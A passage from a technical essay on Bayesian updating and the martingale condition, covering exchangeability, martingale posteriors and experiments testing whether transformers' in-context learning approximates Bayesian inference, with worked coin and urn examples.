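P(H) = P(E1) × P(H | E1) + ... + P(Ek) × P(H | Ek).

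This is the law of total expectation, applied to a proposition. It holds for any credences that obey the laws of probability, and it involves only credences held today. But if she plans to conditionalize, each P(H | Ei) is also the credence she will have in H after learning Ei. Her credence today then equals the average of the credences she may have tomorrow, weighted by her own probabilities of reaching them. This equality is the fixed-event condition. (Van Fraassen's Reflection has the same consequence, but it covers every change of credence, including those that come from drink.)

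The agent who lost 0.10 to the bookie violates the condition. She gave E a credence of 0.5 and H a credence of 0.6 given E, but planned to have a credence of 0.4 in H after learning E. Suppose her credence in H given not-E is 0.2, and she plans to have that credence if she learns not-E. Her credence in H today is 0.4, but her planned credences average 0.3. The gap of 0.1 equals her guaranteed loss because the same formula gives both.

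A test that follows a single proposition can miss a failure to conditionalize. An agent with credence 0.4 in H who planned to keep it at 0.4 whatever she learned would satisfy the condition for H while ignoring the evidence. The condition amounts to conditionalization only if it holds for every proposition and she becomes certain of what she learns. Applying it to "H and E" shows why. Her credence in this proposition will be zero if she learns not-E, so her credence in it today must be P(E) times the credence she will have in H after learning E. Dividing by P(E) gives the conditionalization rule.

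### A fixed event and the next observation

Machine-learning papers usually test a different condition. Berti, Pratelli and Rigo (2004), in *Limit theorems for a class of identically distributed random variables*, call a sequence conditionally identically distributed if, given the observations up to any point, all the later ones have the same distribution. If each observation X is 0 or 1, this means that

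P(X_(n+k) = 1 | first n observations) = P(X_(n+1) = 1 | first n observations)

for every n and every k from 1 upwards. This is the next-observation condition, and Falck and colleagues take it as their definition of the martingale property. It is enough to compare the next observation with the one after it at every point, as Battiston and Cappello (2026), in *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales*, point out, because the equality then carries forward step by step.

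The martingale condition relates two successive predictions. After n observations, a predictor assigns some probability to the next one being 1. Once the predictor sees that observation, it assigns a new probability to the one after being 1.

1. The expected value of the new probability equals the present probability that observation n+2 will be 1. This is the fixed-event condition, applied to observation n+2.
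2. The present probability that observation n+2 will be 1 equals the present probability that observation n+1 will be 1. This is the next-observation condition.

Conditionalization guarantees only the first step. The second is an assumption about the sequence, needed because "the next observation" refers to a different event each time. A forecaster who records her probability of rain for the following day will see the figure drift upwards as the wet season approaches. She can coherently predict this drift in September because each figure is about a different day, but she cannot coherently expect her probability of rain on a fixed day, such as 1 December, to drift.

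The drug trial blurs this distinction because the company asks about patient 51 both times. The second time, however, the list given to the model also includes the invented patients, and the company uses the model's probability for the next entry after them. To treat this number as a revised credence about patient 51, the company has to assume that a patient's place in the list does not affect the model's predictions.

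### Why token probabilities are already conditional probabilities

A language model's next-token probabilities also determine how it updates, so it has no separate updating rule that could conflict with its earlier probabilities. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) uses a standard result, the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which extends the chain rule from finite texts to endless ones. By this theorem, the next-token probabilities for all contexts fix exactly one joint distribution over endless sequences of tokens. The model's next-token probabilities are the conditional probabilities of this distribution, so appending a token to the context has the same effect as conditionalizing on it.

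The earlier predictor gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first flip, then 0.8 after a head and 0.4 after a tail. By the chain rule, it gives two heads a probability of 0.4 and tails then heads 0.2, so before the first flip its probability that the second lands heads is 0.6. This is also the average of 0.8 and 0.4, so the fixed-event condition holds. The condition doesn't require 0.6 to match the initial 0.5, because that was the probability of a different event, heads on the first flip.

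For the same reason, no Dutch book is possible if all the bets are on tokens and all the prices come from the joint distribution. The assumptions of the converse theorem all hold. Exactly one token appears at each position, so the possible pieces of evidence form a partition, and the context records the token without error. The fixed weights determine in advance how the model will respond to every token, so it has a fixed plan for updating. Every token has a positive probability, so every conditional probability is defined. A bookie who bets on the second flip at 0.6 today cannot guarantee himself a profit by betting again at 0.8 or 0.4 tomorrow.

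All this is true of any network that outputs next-token probabilities, even one with random weights. An experiment that checked the fixed-event condition on token events would measure only its own sampling error.

The guarantee covers tokens within a single running text, but not propositions about the world or stated beliefs. It doesn't cover propositions about the world because a "1" in row 51 of a table is a different event from a patient's recovery. As for stated beliefs, a model could be certain to write "30 per cent" when asked about rain and, after any further text, certain to write "60 per cent". Its token probabilities would be coherent, since it predicts its own words correctly. But if the two figures are read as its credences, the model makes the same mistake as the weather forecaster who knows that she will change her mind.

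The guarantee also does not cover answers collected under two different prompts when neither prompt continues the other. The joint distribution assigns conditional probabilities under both prompts but does not require them to agree. For example, a model's prediction for patient 51 can change when the same fifty earlier outcomes are listed in a different order.

Predictions can violate the martingale condition even when one prompt simply extends another, if the experimenter wrote the addition. In *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025) derive two necessary conditions for exchangeability in prompts made of questions with answers. First, shuffling the worked examples should not change the prediction. Second, if the experimenter inserts extra questions and averages over the model's own answers to them, the prediction for the original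 question should not change. The chain rule does not ensure this second condition, because the experimenter supplied the extra questions and their presence may itself change the model's prediction. Jayasekera and colleagues get closer to exchangeability by averaging predictions over shuffled prompts and using only extra questions that leave the average prediction almost unchanged. This produces a separate predictor, built on top of the model, that is more coherent than the model itself.

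### A perfect conditionalizer that fails

Consider a sequence of 0s and 1s in which each item repeats the previous one with probability 0.9. A daily record of whether a patient has a headache might look like this. Suppose a predictor knows the rule and has just seen a 1. Its probability that the next item is 1 is 0.9. The item after that can be 1 in two ways, by staying at 1 twice or by leaving and coming back, so its probability is

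0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

The probability is 0.756 for the third item and approaches 0.5 further ahead. The next-observation condition fails at the first comparison, even though the predictor makes no mistake. Its probability that the item after next is 1 will become 0.9 if a 1 comes next and 0.1 if a 0 does. The weighted average, 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, equals its current probability of 0.82, so the predictor satisfies the fixed-event condition exactly.

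A predictor that learns can fail in the same way as this one, which has nothing to learn. Aswadi and colleagues describe sequences in which the probability of a list depends only on its first item and on how often each value follows each other value. By a theorem of Persi Diaconis and David Freedman, if every value keeps recurring, such a sequence behaves as though someone had drawn a Markov chain's transition probabilities from a prior and then run the chain. A Bayesian predictor starts with that prior, conditionalizes on every item, and gradually learns how likely the chain is to repeat its current value. It still makes different predictions for the next item and the one after.

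A predictor that gives even a small probability to stickiness can also violate the martingale condition. Suppose it gives 90 per cent to a sequence of fair, independent coin flips and 10 per cent to the chain above. The first item has probability 0.5 of being 1 under both, so seeing a 1 leaves these weights unchanged. The predictor then gives the next item a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54 of being 1, and the one after it 0.532. A small violation in a language model could arise in a similar way.

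Falck and colleagues write that a model which violates the martingale property is not following "any reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning". This is too strong as a general claim, because the predictor for the sticky chain violates the property even though it only conditions. A narrower claim holds for clinical trials. Their design guarantees that the order of patients is irrelevant, so a model that violates the property on trial data is not doing Bayesian inference with assumptions that fit the trial. It may still be conditioning, but with a joint distribution that the company has good reason to reject.

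### Passing without learning

A predictor that always gives heads a probability of 0.5 satisfies both conditions, since a constant equals the average of its later values. Its prediction would still be 0.5 after a hundred heads in a row. This is coherent, because a Bayesian whose prior puts all its weight on a fair coin would do the same, whatever the evidence. Testing whether a model learns from its examples therefore requires an additional measurement, such as whether its uncertainty shrinks as the examples accumulate.

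A predictor can also pass while updating in the wrong direction. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.5 for heads, moves to 1/3 if the first flip lands heads and to 2/3 if it lands tails, and then stays there. It treats a head as evidence for tails, but the next-observation condition still holds throughout, because the average prediction after the first flip is 0.5 and the prediction never changes after that.

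### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

The step from coherent prediction to hidden variables goes through a theorem that de Finetti proved about exchangeable sequences. For an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, he showed that exchangeability is equivalent to the following description. Nature draws a number θ from some distribution, and each item is then independently 1 with probability θ. The probability of any particular list with k ones among n items is the average of

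θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n − k)

over that distribution. In the language of Bayesian statistics, the distribution is a prior over θ, and the predictor's forecasts are posterior predictives. Someone whose probabilities for observable outcomes are exchangeable therefore predicts exactly as if she were inferring an unknown bias, whether or not she has ever thought about one. As Falck and colleagues put it for in-context learning, a model's predictions on independent data correspond to a Bayesian model of this kind if and only if they define an exchangeable sequence.

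De Finetti's theorem requires an infinite sequence. If an urn holds one red ball and one white ball and both are drawn in turn, the two orders are equally likely, so the pair is exchangeable, but no mixture of independent draws fits it. Red then white has probability 1/2, whereas independent draws that are each red with probability θ give that order a probability of θ × (1 − θ), which is never more than 1/4. Real prompts are finite, so applying the theorem to a language model means assuming that its probabilities would stay exchangeable however long the sequence became.

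Every exchangeable sequence satisfies the next-observation condition. Swapping items n+1 and n+2 leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the two items must have the same distribution given the first n. The converse is false, as Berti and colleagues show with an urn. The urn starts with one white and one red ball, and each drawn ball goes back with extra balls of its colour. If one ball is added each time, the draws are exchangeable and the predictions are the same as for the coin of unknown bias. Suppose instead that one ball is added after the first draw and two after the second. If the first ball is white, the probability of white is 2/3. It then becomes 4/5 after another white or 2/5 after a red, and (2/3 × 4/5) + (1/3 × 2/5) is again 2/3. The next-observation condition holds, but the draws are not exchangeable, because white-red-red has a probability of 1/10 and red-white-red has a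 probability of 1/15.

This urn gives the second draw more influence than the first. A language model that gave some examples more weight because of their position in the prompt could likewise pass a martingale test even though its predictions depended on the order of the examples. Berti and colleagues prove that a sequence is exchangeable exactly when every finite rearrangement of it satisfies the next-observation condition, so a full test of exchangeability would also have to shuffle the items. They also cite Olav Kallenberg's result that a sequence is exchangeable exactly when it satisfies the next-observation condition and is stationary, which means that a pattern is equally probable wherever in the sequence it begins. The sticky chain is stationary if its first item is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but it fails the next-observation condition. The altered urn satisfies that condition but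 is not stationary.

The difference between the two properties disappears in the long run. Berti and colleagues show that if a sequence satisfies the next-observation condition, the predictions and the observed frequencies converge to the same limit, and the distribution of the remaining items approaches an exchangeable one. The predictor that misread its first flip is a simple case, because the later flips are independent draws. Falck and colleagues use this theorem to argue that a model with the martingale property would treat imputed data as nearly exchangeable after enough real data. But the theorem gives no figure for how much data is enough, and fifty patients may be far too few.

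### The martingale posterior

If a predictor satisfies the next-observation condition, its sample paths can show how uncertain it is about an underlying quantity. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, start from the idea that statistical uncertainty comes from missing observations. Someone who had the outcome of every patient who will ever take the drug would know its recovery rate. So they fill in the missing patients from the predictor:

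1. Draw the next observation from the current prediction and add it to the data.
2. Update the prediction, and repeat until the list is very long.
3. Compute the quantity of interest, such as the recovery rate, from the completed list.
4. Start again from the real data, many times, and collect the results.

The distribution of these results is the martingale posterior. For an ordinary Bayesian predictor, it is identical to the usual posterior, by a theorem Joseph Doob published in 1949. Fong and colleagues illustrate this with ten observations from a bell curve whose mean is unknown. They repeatedly extend the original ten observations with a thousand simulated ones, and the distribution of the final estimates of the mean almost exactly matches the posterior from Bayes' rule.

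With a uniform prior and trial data of 30 recoveries among 50 patients, the simulated recovery rates have a mean of 0.596 and a standard deviation of about 0.067. With 600 recoveries among 1,000 patients, the prediction for the next patient is nearly the same, 0.600, but the standard deviation falls to about 0.015. The spread of the sample paths therefore shows how much evidence supports a forecast, which cannot be determined from a single prediction.

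Fong and colleagues do not require the predictor to come from a prior. They require predictive coherence, which means that the predictions converge as the simulated list grows and that the average of the limits equals the prediction at the start, so that simulation adds no bias. The next-observation condition guarantees both. Predictive coherence differs from the coherence in the betting argument, and Fong and colleagues do not explore how the two are related. The chain-rule argument establishes part of this relationship. Any set of one-step predictions defines a joint distribution, so it is safe from a Dutch book on the observations whether or not it is predictively coherent.

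Battiston and Cappello later weakened the condition. They allow the prediction for the next observation to differ from the prediction for the one after, as long as the gaps shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on do. The predictions still converge, and the sequence becomes exchangeable in the limit. Many familiar forecasting methods satisfy this weaker condition but not the original one, including methods that estimate a distribution by smoothing over the data points. *Limit theorems for almost conditionally identically distributed random variables* (2026) develops the mathematics of such sequences further. The sticky chain fails even the weaker condition, because its gap is 0.08 at every step and its predictions never converge.

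A model may give usable results without meeting even the relaxed condition. In *TabMGP*, Ng, Fong and colleagues (2026) built martingale posteriors from TabPFN, a transformer trained on synthetic tables to imitate Bayesian prediction. Their checks suggested that TabPFN satisfies neither the original condition nor the relaxed one, yet the ranges it produced contained the true value about as often as they should have. Ng and colleagues conclude that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. They also say that TabPFN suits the method better than an ordinary language model does, because its predictions do not depend on the order of the rows and it was trained for Bayesian prediction rather than to continue text.

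### Whose probabilities the average uses

Both conditions weight the later predictions by the predictor's own probabilities. If the later observations come from somewhere else, the average can shift although the predictor is coherent. Suppose a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, and a forecaster with a uniform prior has not yet seen it flipped. By her own lights, her probability of heads is as likely to fall to 1/3 as to rise to 2/3. An outsider who knows the bias expects it to be

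0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.63

after one flip, and 0.9 eventually. He can predict the direction of her revisions, and he will make money on average by betting on heads at her price of 0.5. But he will lose the bet if the first flip is a tail, so he has no Dutch book. His advantage is that he knows more about the coin.

A martingale posterior can be wrong for the same reason, since it consists of the predictor's own simulations. *Bagged Martingale Posteriors* (Wang, Fong and Frazier, 2026) gives a regression example in which the predictive model does not match the process that produced the data. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time did so 78.5 per cent of the time.

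An experiment can also weight the possible next observations wrongly. Many programs that generate text favour the likelier tokens more strongly than the model's probabilities do, and in the extreme case they always pick the likeliest one. A coin forecaster who has seen one head gives another head a probability of 2/3. If the program then always appends a head, the next prediction rises to 3/4 on every run, so a coherent predictor appears to drift.

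Tests that supply real evidence also have to average over many questions, because the truth about any one question is fixed. A well-calibrated agent with a credence of 0.5 in H who receives a report that is correct 80 per cent of the time will move to 0.8 or 0.2. If H is true, her credence after the report averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and if H is false it averages 0.32. Her credence therefore tends to move towards the truth on any single question. The movements cancel only over a collection of questions in which the propositions she gives a credence of 0.5 are true half the time.

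Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, asks how much an analyst can infer from people's beliefs alone. A large group of people share the same prior, and each receives a private signal. The analyst sees their beliefs before and after the signals but does not know how probable they thought each signal was. In one example, everyone begins with a credence of 0.5 in some state of the world. Afterwards, a quarter of them have a credence of 0.8 and the rest are certain of it. The average has risen from 0.5 to 0.95, and nobody's credence has fallen.

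Even so, they may all be conditionalizing. The table gives probabilities that would account for their behaviour.

| Signal | Probability they gave it | Share who received it | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.3125 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| second | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| third | 0.4375 | 0 | 0 |

The later credences, weighted by their probabilities, average 0.5, as the fixed-event condition requires. A signal against the proposition had seemed quite possible, but none arrived. Molavi proves that when there are finitely many possible states and the prior gives each of them some probability, any pattern of later beliefs is consistent with Bayesian updating under some set of expectations, unless a belief rises from zero.

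Bayesian updating is easier to refute if we assume more about those expectations. If people are right about how often each signal occurs, the average later belief must equal the prior, and Molavi shows that this is the only further restriction. Eran Shmaya and Leeat Yariv proposed a weaker assumption, that people expect all and only the signals that can actually occur. If there are two possible later beliefs, the prior must then lie between them, so a prior of 0.5 followed by either 0.8 or 1 would count against Bayesian updating. In a later paper, *Misspecified Bayesianism* (2025), Molavi doubts that researchers can test Bayesian updating at all in many settings. His results do exclude some patterns when the possible states have no upper limit, such as later beliefs that give extreme values far more weight than the prior did.

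These results assume that the analyst sees only beliefs about a fixed state. Forecasts of the observations themselves are more informative, and *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) mentions work by Drew Fudenberg and Giacomo Lanzani on when a series of one-step forecasts could come from Bayesian learning about independent draws from an unknown distribution. A researcher with access to a language model's token probabilities can learn even more, because she can sample the model's expectations about later tokens directly. But when someone else wrote the evidence, such as a news article or a doctor's report, and the model states its belief as a percentage, the researcher sees only what Molavi's analyst sees unless she also finds out what evidence the model expected.

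## Theory and small trained models that treat in-context learning as Bayesian

Whether a sequence of predictions could come from Bayesian updating depends on what the predictor expected to see. Nobody knows this for a model trained on internet text. But researchers who generate all of a network's training data can calculate what an ideal learner would expect after training on it. Several groups have trained small networks on such data to test the theory that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference.

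### Inferring a concept from a prompt

Xie, Liang and colleagues proposed the theory in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). In their example, a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability, although its developers never trained it to learn from examples. Xie and colleagues attribute this ability to training on documents, which tend to stay on one subject. A network that infers from the first few sentences that a text is a biography can predict the later sentences more easily, and the same kind of inference works on a prompt.

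In their model of pretraining text, each document begins with a random draw of a latent concept from a prior. A hidden Markov model then produces the words. It moves at random through a series of unobserved states and emits a token from each, and the concept sets the probabilities of the moves. In a biography, the states might run from name to nationality to occupation. Xie and colleagues assume that the language model fits the resulting distribution of documents exactly. Its prediction after a prompt is then the sum, over all concepts, of

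p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt).

If the concepts form a continuum, the sum becomes an integral. This is the posterior predictive, with the concept as the latent task.

The proof is difficult mainly because prompts do not look like the pretraining documents. A biography moves from a nationality to an occupation, whereas the prompt jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Each such jump is improbable under the true concept and could count as evidence for a wrong one. To limit this effect, Xie and colleagues assume that a delimiter, such as a line break, separates the examples and is not much more likely under one concept than another, and that each example starts roughly as text normally does after a delimiter. They also assume that the prompt's concept is among those in the pretraining data and gives every part of the prompt a nonzero probability.

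The proof compares each rival concept with the true one. After n examples, the evidence has multiplied the rival's relative weight by exp(n × r), where r is the average log likelihood ratio per example. If r settles at −0.5, ten examples reduce the rival's weight by a factor of about 150, and twenty reduce it by about 22,000. The tokens inside each example lower r, while the unnatural joins between examples can raise it. The theorem requires the tokens' effect to outweigh that of the joins for every rival, which is easier when the examples are long. The model's most likely answer then becomes the most likely answer under the true concept as the number of examples grows without limit. This would hold whether the model gave "Polish" a probability of 0.6 or 0.95, so the result has little bearing on the exact probabilities that a martingale test compares.

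Xie and colleagues also trained networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text with five concepts. The networks answered more accurately when prompts had more or longer examples. They failed to learn in context if the training text had only one concept, or if the prompts used concepts that the training text lacked. Rearranging the same four examples changed the accuracy of a four-layer transformer by 10 to 40 percentage points. Some of this variation may be correct behaviour, because successive examples are not independent under a hidden Markov model. But the four-layer network had not learned the distribution fully, since its loss was higher than that of deeper networks (1.50 against 1.33). This may also have contributed to the variation, and this experiment is not enough to separate the two causes.

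### Why low log loss leads to Bayesian predictions

Xie and colleagues assumed that the model fits its training distribution. A more general argument, which doesn't require hidden Markov models, gives a reason to expect this. Suppose a researcher generates each training sequence by drawing a latent task from a prior and then drawing data from that task, and the network receives only the data. The predictor with the lowest average log loss is then the posterior predictive.

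If 500 coins land heads with probability 0.8 and another 500 with probability 0.2, then on average 400 coins from the first group and 100 from the second land heads on the first flip. Of these 500, an average of 320 + 20 = 340 land heads again. A network that has seen one head therefore predicts best by giving the next head a probability of 340/500, or 0.68. A Bayesian who knew the prior would give the 0.8 bias a posterior probability of 0.8 after one head, so her forecast would also be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

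The general proof has two steps. Fix a context, and let p(y) be the frequency with which y comes next in the training data after that context. A network that predicts q(y) has an average loss of

−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)].

The first sum on the right does not depend on the network. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. So the best prediction is p itself. In the coin example, predicting 0.8 instead of 0.68 would add 0.04 to the average loss. The second step uses the way the researcher made the data. Because a task came first, the law of total probability gives

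p(y | context) = Σ p(y | task, context) × p(task | context),

summed over the tasks, and this is the posterior predictive. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, call the result well known and point out that it applies to any architecture. It identifies the best possible function without establishing that a given network can represent it or that training will find it.

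### What the argument leaves open

Real networks have finite capacity and see finite data, and training may stop before the loss reaches its minimum. The average loss also weights each context by how often it occurs, so a network could predict poorly in contexts that hardly ever appear in training with little effect on that average. A column of fifty trial outcomes followed by a hundred invented ones is presumably rare on the internet, so the argument gives only weak reasons to expect good predictions there.

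Even a language model with the lowest possible loss on text could fail a martingale test while conditionalizing perfectly, like the earlier mixture of a fair coin and a sticky chain. Only the second step of the proof is about latent tasks, and it does not require exchangeable data. Natural text is not exchangeable. The sentences of a biography make little sense in another order, and many lists are ordered too, such as an alphabetical index or a log of daily temperatures. A column of 0s and 1s could belong to several kinds of document, and an ideal predictor of text would average over them. If some of those kinds have order-dependent entries, its forecasts will depend on order.

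*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) assumes that the examples of a task are exchangeable. The ideal forecast therefore ignores their order, and Fan counts any effect of order in a real transformer as a departure from the ideal. This is reasonable if the training data have that structure, but for a model trained on text, even the ideal predictor may be somewhat sensitive to order.

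*Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) notes that de Finetti's theorem applies to a transformer only if the transformer's own joint distribution is exchangeable. But transformers receive information about each token's position, so they have to learn to ignore position where it is irrelevant. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) reports that pretrained models do not, in general, satisfy the identities of exact Bayesian prediction on exchangeable data.

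### How close small networks come

Agarwal and colleagues designed tasks with a known posterior and far too many possibilities to memorize. One task uses a secret code that pairs each of 20 symbols with a different one of 20 outputs. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 such codes, and each training sequence used a new one. After some pairs have appeared, every unused output is equally likely for a new symbol, so the correct uncertainty with four outputs left is 2 bits. A transformer with 2.7 million weights matched the correct uncertainty to within 0.003 bits on average. Because different distributions can have the same uncertainty, Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions, which agreed closely.

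In a second task, a hidden Markov model with five states generated the sequence. A header described the model's probabilities, and the transformer had to track the hidden state. The average error was 0.000075 bits at the training length of 20 steps and 0.029 bits at 50 steps. Such a transformer would fail a martingale test for the same reason a predictor of the sticky chain would.

The architecture made a large difference. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time into a fixed-size memory, solved the secret code as well as a transformer did, but its uncertainty on the hidden-state task was off by 0.41 bits. A simple feed-forward network failed both tasks. Transformers also differed from one another. One that Agarwal and colleagues trained for the architecture comparison had an error of 0.049 bits on the hidden-state task, about 650 times that of their best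 model, which had nearly the same number of weights. The log-loss argument applies equally to all these networks, so the differences come from what each can represent and what training finds.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, tested whether a network learns the prior behind its data. They trained one transformer on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, equally often, and another on coins with biases spread uniformly from 0 to 1. They tested both on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8. Over 256 predictions, the first transformer's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. For exact Bayesian predictors with the corresponding priors, the difference was 2.290 bits.

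Less obvious structure was harder to learn. In another of Feder and Urbanke's tasks, each of 16 labels stood for a pair of hidden values that changed independently, and the assignment of labels to pairs was new in every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, two-layer transformers still predicted about as badly as a Bayesian who did not know the pairs existed, with an excess loss of 0.13 to 0.14 bits per token. Eight-layer transformers with more training reached 0.040 bits, compared with 0.038 for a Bayesian who knew the structure but not the assignment.

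Feder and Urbanke also used the Bayesian predictor to forecast mistakes. For a related task with a fixed assignment of 64 labels, they scrambled the labels at test time, so that the data no longer fitted any source in the training family. They calculated from the training family alone that a Bayesian's excess loss would settle at 2.237 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, the excess loss was 2.309 for the transformer and 2.299 for the Bayesian predictor on the same sequences. The transformer predicted badly because it had learned the wrong assumptions for the test, but it still updated much as a Bayesian with those assumptions would.

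All these tests use symbols that had the same roles in training. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, tested whether an inference learned with one set of symbols carries over to another. In their data, a cause is "plus" or "minus" with equal probability, and each of two effects matches it with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.8 and both effects are plus, the odds that the cause is plus are 4 × 4 to 1, which is a probability of about 94 per cent. If the effects disagree, the odds are even. The task had three versions with different symbols. In one version, the transformers never learned from a case in which the cause came after both effects, so they had to extend the inference from the other two.

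The transformers, which had only 4,051 weights, did this approximately. Their error on the untrained cases was about ten times their overall error but far below that of a random baseline. They also treated the two effects as interchangeable, to within their general margin of error. Mohammadpour and Franke found a direction in the network's internal activity that tracked the evidence about the cause. Altering the activity changed the later predictions as Bayes' rule implies.

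### Which prior a network learns

In the coin experiments, the training data covered every bias that the network would meet, but a language model's training text covers only some of the tasks that people might put in a prompt. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied incomplete coverage with artificial data in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights. Each example gives eight input numbers and their weighted sum plus noise, and the transformer predicts this output for a new set of inputs. They drew a fixed number of tasks at random and trained the transformer only on those.

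Two Bayesian predictors serve as references. One has a prior over only the training tasks, which gives it the lowest possible training loss. The other has a bell-shaped prior over all possible weights and makes the same forecasts as ridge regression, a standard method that fits the weights while pulling them towards zero. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Training on more data from the same tasks made the transformer more like the first predictor below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, but more like ridge regression above it, where its training loss was higher than the first predictor's.

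Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour "non-Bayesian" because it departs from Bayesian inference with the training tasks as the prior. But ridge regression is also Bayesian inference, with a broader prior. Both predictors treat the examples as exchangeable, so both would pass a martingale test. The result counts against the claim that a network's implicit prior is always the distribution of its training tasks, but it does not show whether the network's predictions are coherent.

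The prior can also change during training. Madhur Panwar and colleagues had noticed that transformers trained on an intermediate number of tasks first come close to ridge regression and later specialize in the training tasks. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) reproduced this and explained it as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity that shifts during training. On their account, transformers learn ridge regression first because it is simpler, then move to the more complex solution once its lower loss matters more. The researchers' estimates of the networks' complexity supported this explanation.

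A network that is partway between two Bayesian solutions need not be Bayesian. Suppose its forecast for a coin is always the equal-weight average of two forecasts, one that assumes a fair coin and one based on a uniform prior over the bias. After one head, its probability of another head is (0.5 + 0.667) / 2 = 0.583. Its next forecast will be 0.625 after a head and 0.5 after a tail, and the probability-weighted average of these is 0.573, which is below the current forecast. The two differ because the network never changes the weights on its two component forecasts. A Bayesian who began with equal weights would shift weight towards "unknown bias" after a second head, raising her forecast to 0.643, and the average would stay at 0.583. Incomplete training could therefore cause a violation of the martingale property even with exchangeable data.

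### Reading beliefs from sample paths

These comparisons are mostly between a network's predictions and those of a reference predictor. Aswadi and colleagues argue that similar predictions can come from very different posteriors. The two coin priors in Feder and Urbanke's experiment illustrate this. After three heads in a row, a uniform prior gives another head a probability of 0.80, and the prior on 0.2 and 0.8 gives it 0.79. But the second posterior puts 98 per cent of its probability on a bias of 0.8, while the first is spread over a wide range of biases.

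Aswadi and colleagues give an example from regression in which a single observation shows that two unknown weights add up to about 1. A bell-shaped prior leads to a posterior centred on 0.5 for each weight. A prior on which most weights are near zero makes it more likely that one weight is about 1 and the other about 0, without indicating which is which. Both posteriors have a mean of 0.5 for each weight, so both give an average forecast of 0 for the difference between the weights. However, the difference is likely to be near 0 under the first prior and near 1 or −1 under the second.

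Two predictors that agreed after every possible history would have the same joint distribution, and so would imply the same beliefs about a coin's bias. But an experiment checks only some histories, or only average forecasts, so predictors that agree in it may still imply different beliefs. Sample paths help because they show how a network's predictions would develop. Aswadi and colleagues use predictive Monte Carlo, a technique from the statisticians Sandra Fortini and Sonia Petrone. It follows the same steps as the martingale posterior, and the researcher estimates the latent task from each completed path. These estimates approximate the network's implicit posterior, or its implicit prior if the paths start from an empty prompt.

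For the coin, Aswadi and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on coins with uniformly distributed biases. They gave it 32 flips, of which 5 were ones and 27 were zeros, and generated 1,000 paths of 450 further flips. The exact posterior is a Beta(6, 28) distribution, whose density at bias θ is proportional to

θ^5 × (1 − θ)^27.

Its mean is 6/34, or 0.176, and its standard deviation is 0.064. The share of ones in the completed paths followed this distribution closely, and the paths from an empty prompt followed the uniform prior. Together, these results indicate that the network had learned the prior and updated it correctly. Stopping after 450 flips loses little accuracy, since an exact Bayesian's completed paths would have a standard deviation of 0.062 instead of 0.064.

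The same procedure works for other kinds of data if the researcher changes what she estimates from each path.

| Data | Latent task | Estimate from a completed path |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | bias | share of ones |
| Draws from an urn with 12 outcomes | 12 proportions | share of each outcome |
| Regression with 8 inputs | 8 weights | best-fitting weights |
| Markov chain with 10 states | probabilities of moving between states | share of each kind of move |

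For the last three kinds, Aswadi and colleagues varied the number of training tasks, as Raventós and colleagues had. With four training tasks for the Markov chains and eight for the others, the recovered prior matched the set of training tasks. After a prompt from one of those tasks, the recovered posterior matched the exact one, though less closely for the Markov chains, which have 90 unknown quantities. The threshold in the number of tasks and the temporary phase of generalization also appeared in the posteriors. For the urns, with prompts of 16 draws, the shift with the number of tasks was visible in the posteriors but not in the predictions.

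When the regression network was given a prompt from a task outside its training set, the recovered posterior matched neither reference. The network may have had an implicit posterior that differed from both, or the method may have failed. Sample paths represent a posterior only if the network's joint distribution is exchangeable, at least in the long run, or has the corresponding property for Markov chains, and Aswadi and colleagues could not check this directly. Agreement with a known answer is evidence that the method worked, but a mismatch could have either cause.

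### From small networks to models trained on text

Experiments with small networks show that transformers can carry out Bayesian inference almost exactly, and that training on log loss is enough to produce it. This removes one objection to the theory of Xie and colleagues. It does not show that a model trained on text works the same way, and Agarwal and colleagues leave that question open.

A direct comparison would need a reference predictor, and nobody can calculate one for ordinary text. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks, or how to measure the diversity of those tasks. Predictive Monte Carlo does not need a reference, but the researcher must decide what to estimate from each path. If a language model treats a column of 0s and 1s as a sticky chain, the share of 1s summarizes its beliefs poorly, and the researcher would have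 to count the moves between 0 and 1. Aswadi and colleagues say they do not know whether the method transfers to language models.

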